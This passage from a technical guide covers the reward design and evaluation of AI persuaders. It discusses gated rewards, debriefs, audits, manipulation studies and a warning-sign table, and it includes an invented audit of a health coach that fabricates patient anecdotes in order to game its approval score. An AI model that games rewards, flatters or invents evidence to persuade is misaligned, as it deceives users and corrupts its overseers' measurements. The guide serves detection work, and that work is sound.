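1. Collect fully debriefed ratings from real users of several existing persuaders, including some that flatter or mislead, with consent and a full correction afterwards. A predictor can't penalise tactics that it has never seen users reject.

2. Train a model to predict two things: the chance that a user's m will pass the gate, and the b of users for whom it does. Test it on a persuader that was missing from its training data. New users of a familiar persuader are too easy a test, because reinforcement learning will produce a persuader that the predictor doesn't know.

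3. Train the persuader to imitate audited conversations from a stronger model. In the Old Bailey experiments, this improved the trade-off between honesty and persuasion. It should also help more conversations pass the gate from the start, so that fewer groups consist entirely of zeros.

4. Run short trials with predicted b as the only reward, then with predicted m as the only reward, and read the transcripts. This is a cheap way to find the shortcuts that each rating invites. Li and colleagues used similar trials to decide which reward to trust, choosing the one that changed the model least. In their experiments this always picked correctness. It may not work for b and m, because both could have shortcuts, but the transcripts would still be informative.

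5. Start the main run with a reward that combines the audit and the predictions. A conversation that fails the audit gets zero. Any other conversation gets:

   chance of passing the gate × (1 + λ × predicted b) / (1 + λ)

This is the expected value of the gated score, and it doesn't jump at the threshold. With an 80% chance of passing, a predicted b of 0.5 and λ at 1, the reward is 0.60. An effective enough lie can outweigh the 0.3 penalty, and giving zero for a failed audit prevents this. If nearly every conversation fails the audit at first, the designer can begin with a penalty for each false claim, then switch to giving zero for a failed audit once enough conversations pass.

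6. Pause after a few dozen steps and let real users talk to the current version, with full debriefs. Fabrication had multiplied within 100 steps in the Old Bailey runs, so a check at the end of training comes too late. If the real ratings fall while the predicted ones rise, go back to an earlier version of the persuader and retrain the predictor on the new conversations before continuing.

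## Checking for gaming and reporting results

Debriefing real users partway through training can reveal a persuader that scores well only with the model that predicts users' ratings. To catch a persuader that real users approve of because the debrief missed something, a designer also needs checks that are never used in the reward.

Teams should also avoid using check results in routine training decisions. If a team tries twenty versions of a persuader and keeps whichever does best on a check, it has selected for conversations that pass the check, much as training on the check would have. The team could hold back part of each check and use it only on the version it plans to release.

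### A fuller debrief, a follow-up and a quiz

Software can write a routine debrief in seconds, but the debrief will miss things. For a random tenth of users, a person should read the whole transcript, check every claim and write a fuller debrief. These users see the fuller debrief instead of the routine one, then give b and m. If their average m is much lower than everyone else's, the routine debrief is leaving out something users would object to. The other users should get any important corrections after they give their ratings.

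Some fall in ratings after a debrief is normal. After Smith and colleagues revealed their AI's hidden aim, users who had seen no warnings rated its advice 0.98 points more biased on a 7-point scale. Users who had seen detailed warnings already thought the advice biased, and their bias rating rose by only 0.30 points. But even they rated the advice 0.61 points less accurate than before. So a designer should first measure how much a fuller debrief lowers the ratings of a persuader known to be honest.

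A follow-up a few weeks later measures b again. It needs the same kind of comparison, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

The designer should also test whether users end up better informed. A short quiz on the topic, with questions the developers haven't seen, can reveal misleading omissions that wouldn't appear in a list of false claims. Someone who has heard only the case for a four-day week may score well on its benefits and badly on its drawbacks. A group that didn't have the conversation should take the same quiz, to show what people already knew.

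### Auditing tactics separately from belief change

If the reward already includes a transcript audit, the held-out audit needs different auditors, preferably people, because the persuader may have learned during training what the first auditors miss.

An audit can't measure how far users' beliefs moved. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, in some cases while it pursued a hidden aim. They then scored the conversations with nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (between −0.05 and 0.04), and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. AI models asked to predict the shift did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their predictions were still off by about 14 to 17 points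 out of 100 on average.

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how often it changes beliefs and behaviour. Its nine experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told either to manipulate people or not to deceive them.

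Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how often they moved in the intended direction. People who "switched" started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. People who "strengthened" started neutral or already in agreement, and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Change in view | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
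|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investments: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The small differences between the two AI versions in the policy rows could be due to chance, even though one version manipulated far more often. The manipulative version did reliably better on both health measures and at strengthening investment preferences. The researchers also gave people chances to act, for example by signing a petition or putting part of their bonus into an investment. The two versions didn't reliably differ on any of these actions.

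The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success. The direct evidence comes only from public policy, because that was the only area where they had validated their method of counting tactics. In health, where the instruction to manipulate seems to have made the model more persuasive, they didn't measure how often the model followed it. Still, the policy result shows that a persuader can become much more manipulative without any visible change in how many people it persuades.

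User ratings did little to reveal the difference either. In the policy conversations, people rated both versions about 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness and the manipulative version only slightly lower for balance (3.50 against 3.70). In the health conversations, they rated the manipulative version more helpful (3.16 against 2.71). They gave these ratings before the debrief, so m should distinguish the versions better, but an audit is clearly still needed even when users are satisfied.

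The model that counted the tactics for the audit labeled 95% of clear examples correctly, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Anyone who uses a model as the auditor should also have people read a sample of the transcripts.

### Comparing opinion change with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll offers a standard that doesn't depend on users' approval of the AI. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss proposals in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind about it.

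*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. A quarter of them talked about travel, and the rest talked about proposals from the polls, which ranged from a wealth tax to rules for chatbots. For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the poll.

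Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This held for questions about both American politics and chatbots, and is unlikely to be a coincidence. The travel group showed no such pattern, so thinking about the questions or using a chatbot wasn't enough to produce it.

Deliberation in the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a fellow citizen from the other party would, but didn't test this.

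The six models had similar effects on opinion, but participants rated the conversations quite differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A persuader's m could therefore change while its influence on opinion stayed the same, which is a good reason to have an outside standard.

This standard is limited, though. It compares averages, so a persuader could match a poll perfectly by lying. The models in *DeliberationBench* were not instructed to persuade, only to keep their name and maker secret. A persuader with an assigned conclusion will often have to argue against the direction of the poll, so the comparison mainly suits systems that can choose what to argue. Polls also cover few topics and go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for this reason, and all their data come from the United States.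 Experts choose the briefing materials, and their choices may be biased. An AI might also have important information that the citizens never heard, and then differing from the poll would count in its favor.

Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A large mismatch is best treated as a reason to read the transcripts.

### Warning signs

These patterns are inferences from how the formulas work and from the related experiments. None of them proves that a persuader is gaming the score.

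| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| m rises while the audit worsens | The debrief misses a new tactic | Whether m falls with the fuller debrief |
| m bunches just above the gate | Training stops improving the method once it passes | Ratings of a version trained without the gate |
| b holds right after the debrief but falls at follow-up | Users defended a view they hadn't really adopted, or later learned what the AI left out | Users' reasons, and the usual fall for an honest persuader |
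| The score rises as the AI persuades fewer users | It agrees with anyone who resists | The score across all users |
| b and m rise together, but the arguments are no better | Flattery | Ratings by outsiders who read the transcripts |
| b and m rise, but quiz results get worse | One-sided evidence | Important facts missing from the transcripts |
| The score and the dropout rate rise together | Unhappy users leave before rating | When they leave, and the lowest possible score |
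| Average m is steady, but more users rate it near zero | The AI puts pressure on the users who are easiest to sway | Results for groups defined before the conversation |

Bunching at the gate is easy to misread. If users answer from 0 to 10 and the gate is at 0.6, many answers of 6 could mean that the persuader does just enough to pass, or that people like to answer 6. A version of the persuader trained without the gate would show how common that answer normally is.

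### One audit from sign to diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company trains an AI health coach to persuade smokers that quitting now would noticeably improve their health. The score for each conversation is b if m is at least 0.6, and zero otherwise. The company tests one version in January and another in March, each with 1,000 users, and gives the fuller debrief to a random 200 users in each group.

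| Measure | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, routine debrief | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average m, routine debrief | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Conversations that fail the held-out audit | 5% | 24% |
| Average m, fuller debrief | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average score, fuller debrief | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The first two rows look like progress. The warning sign is that m rose while the audit got much worse.

To check whether the auditors have become stricter, the company mixes transcripts from both months, removes the dates and has the auditors read them again. The failure rates stay the same. The company also tries the January version on 200 new users, to check whether the March users were more generous. The new users give it an average m of 0.71, almost the same as before, so generosity doesn't explain the rise either.

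The last thing to check is the debrief. The fuller version lowers m by 0.02 for the January coach, which could easily be chance, but by 0.13 for the March coach. The auditors compare the failed conversations and find that in 20% of all March conversations, the coach describes a former patient who doesn't exist, usually someone of the user's age who quit just in time. The routine debrief misses these stories because its software checks statistics but not anecdotes.

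In conversations where the coach invented a patient, m averages 0.87 after the routine debrief and 0.30 after the fuller one. In the other conversations, it averages 0.77 and 0.75, so the fall is almost entirely due to that tactic. If m had fallen by a similar amount in every conversation, the more likely explanation would have been that the fuller debrief made users suspicious of the coach in general.

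The company should add anecdotes to the routine debrief and to the audit used in training, then retrain from a version that predates the habit of inventing patients. Training will then discourage invented patients but may favour other claims that software can't easily check, such as what "most doctors" privately think, so the next held-out audit should look for those.

### For and against publishing a single number

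A health service choosing between five anti-smoking coaches has to rank them. If the developers publish only separate ratings, each can advertise the one that makes its product look best, and buyers will combine the ratings differently. Fixing a formula for combining the ratings before the test prevents this. It also allows a clear release rule, such as "no release below 0.5", which is harder to dispute after the results are known.

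The main objection to a single score is that it hides which rating fell. If a coach's score drops from 0.60 to 0.45, its users may have started to reject the belief, the method or both, and each problem needs a different solution. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* similarly argues for detailed profiles over "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". Developers can also use a published score to sell their products, which gives them a reason to choose easy topics and write debriefs with little detail.

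If one coach is ahead on both b and m, buyers can tell which is better without a composite score. The composite decides the order only when one coach is ahead on b and the other on m, and that is when buyers most need to see both ratings.

Release rules don't need a composite either. A developer can set separate minimums for b, m and the audit, and hold back any system that misses one. Google DeepMind (2026) already has a threshold specific to manipulation, an exploratory "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. It also uses its manipulation evaluations in testing new models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the manipulation level alongside levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

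On balance, setting a separate minimum for each rating is better for deciding whether to release a persuader. A composite score is reasonable for ranking persuaders, provided that both ratings always appear next to it.

### The minimum report

Suppose 1,000 people start a test and 880 finish the debrief. Their answers, again invented, might look like this:

| | Approve of the method | Don't approve |
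|---|---|---|
| Changed their view and stand by it | 360 | 90 |
| Changed their view but don't stand by it | 100 | 50 |
| Didn't change their view | 210 | 70 |

The first two rows are the two-by-two table that every report should include. The third row prevents a developer from hiding the people its system failed to persuade. Readers can use these counts to calculate the score under other formulas. Among the 600 people who changed their view, the joint endorsement rate is 60%, while an equal-weight average of the two approval rates is about 76%. A reader who saw only the 76% could easily think that three-quarters of users approved of both their new belief and the method used to persuade them.

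Besides the table, a report needs at least:

- The average b and the average m, with margins of error and the number of users behind each. The table turns ratings into yes or no, so it can't distinguish mild approval from enthusiasm.
- The formula, including any weights and how it treats people who didn't change their view.
- The thresholds for the gate and for counting someone as endorsing or as having changed their view, with the date on which the developer fixed them.
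- The full text of the debrief, with a few examples of the parts that vary between conversations.
- The dropout rate, and when people left. Here it is 12%. If none of the 120 missing people would have endorsed both the belief and the method, the joint rate among everyone who started is 36%. If all of them would have, it is 48%.
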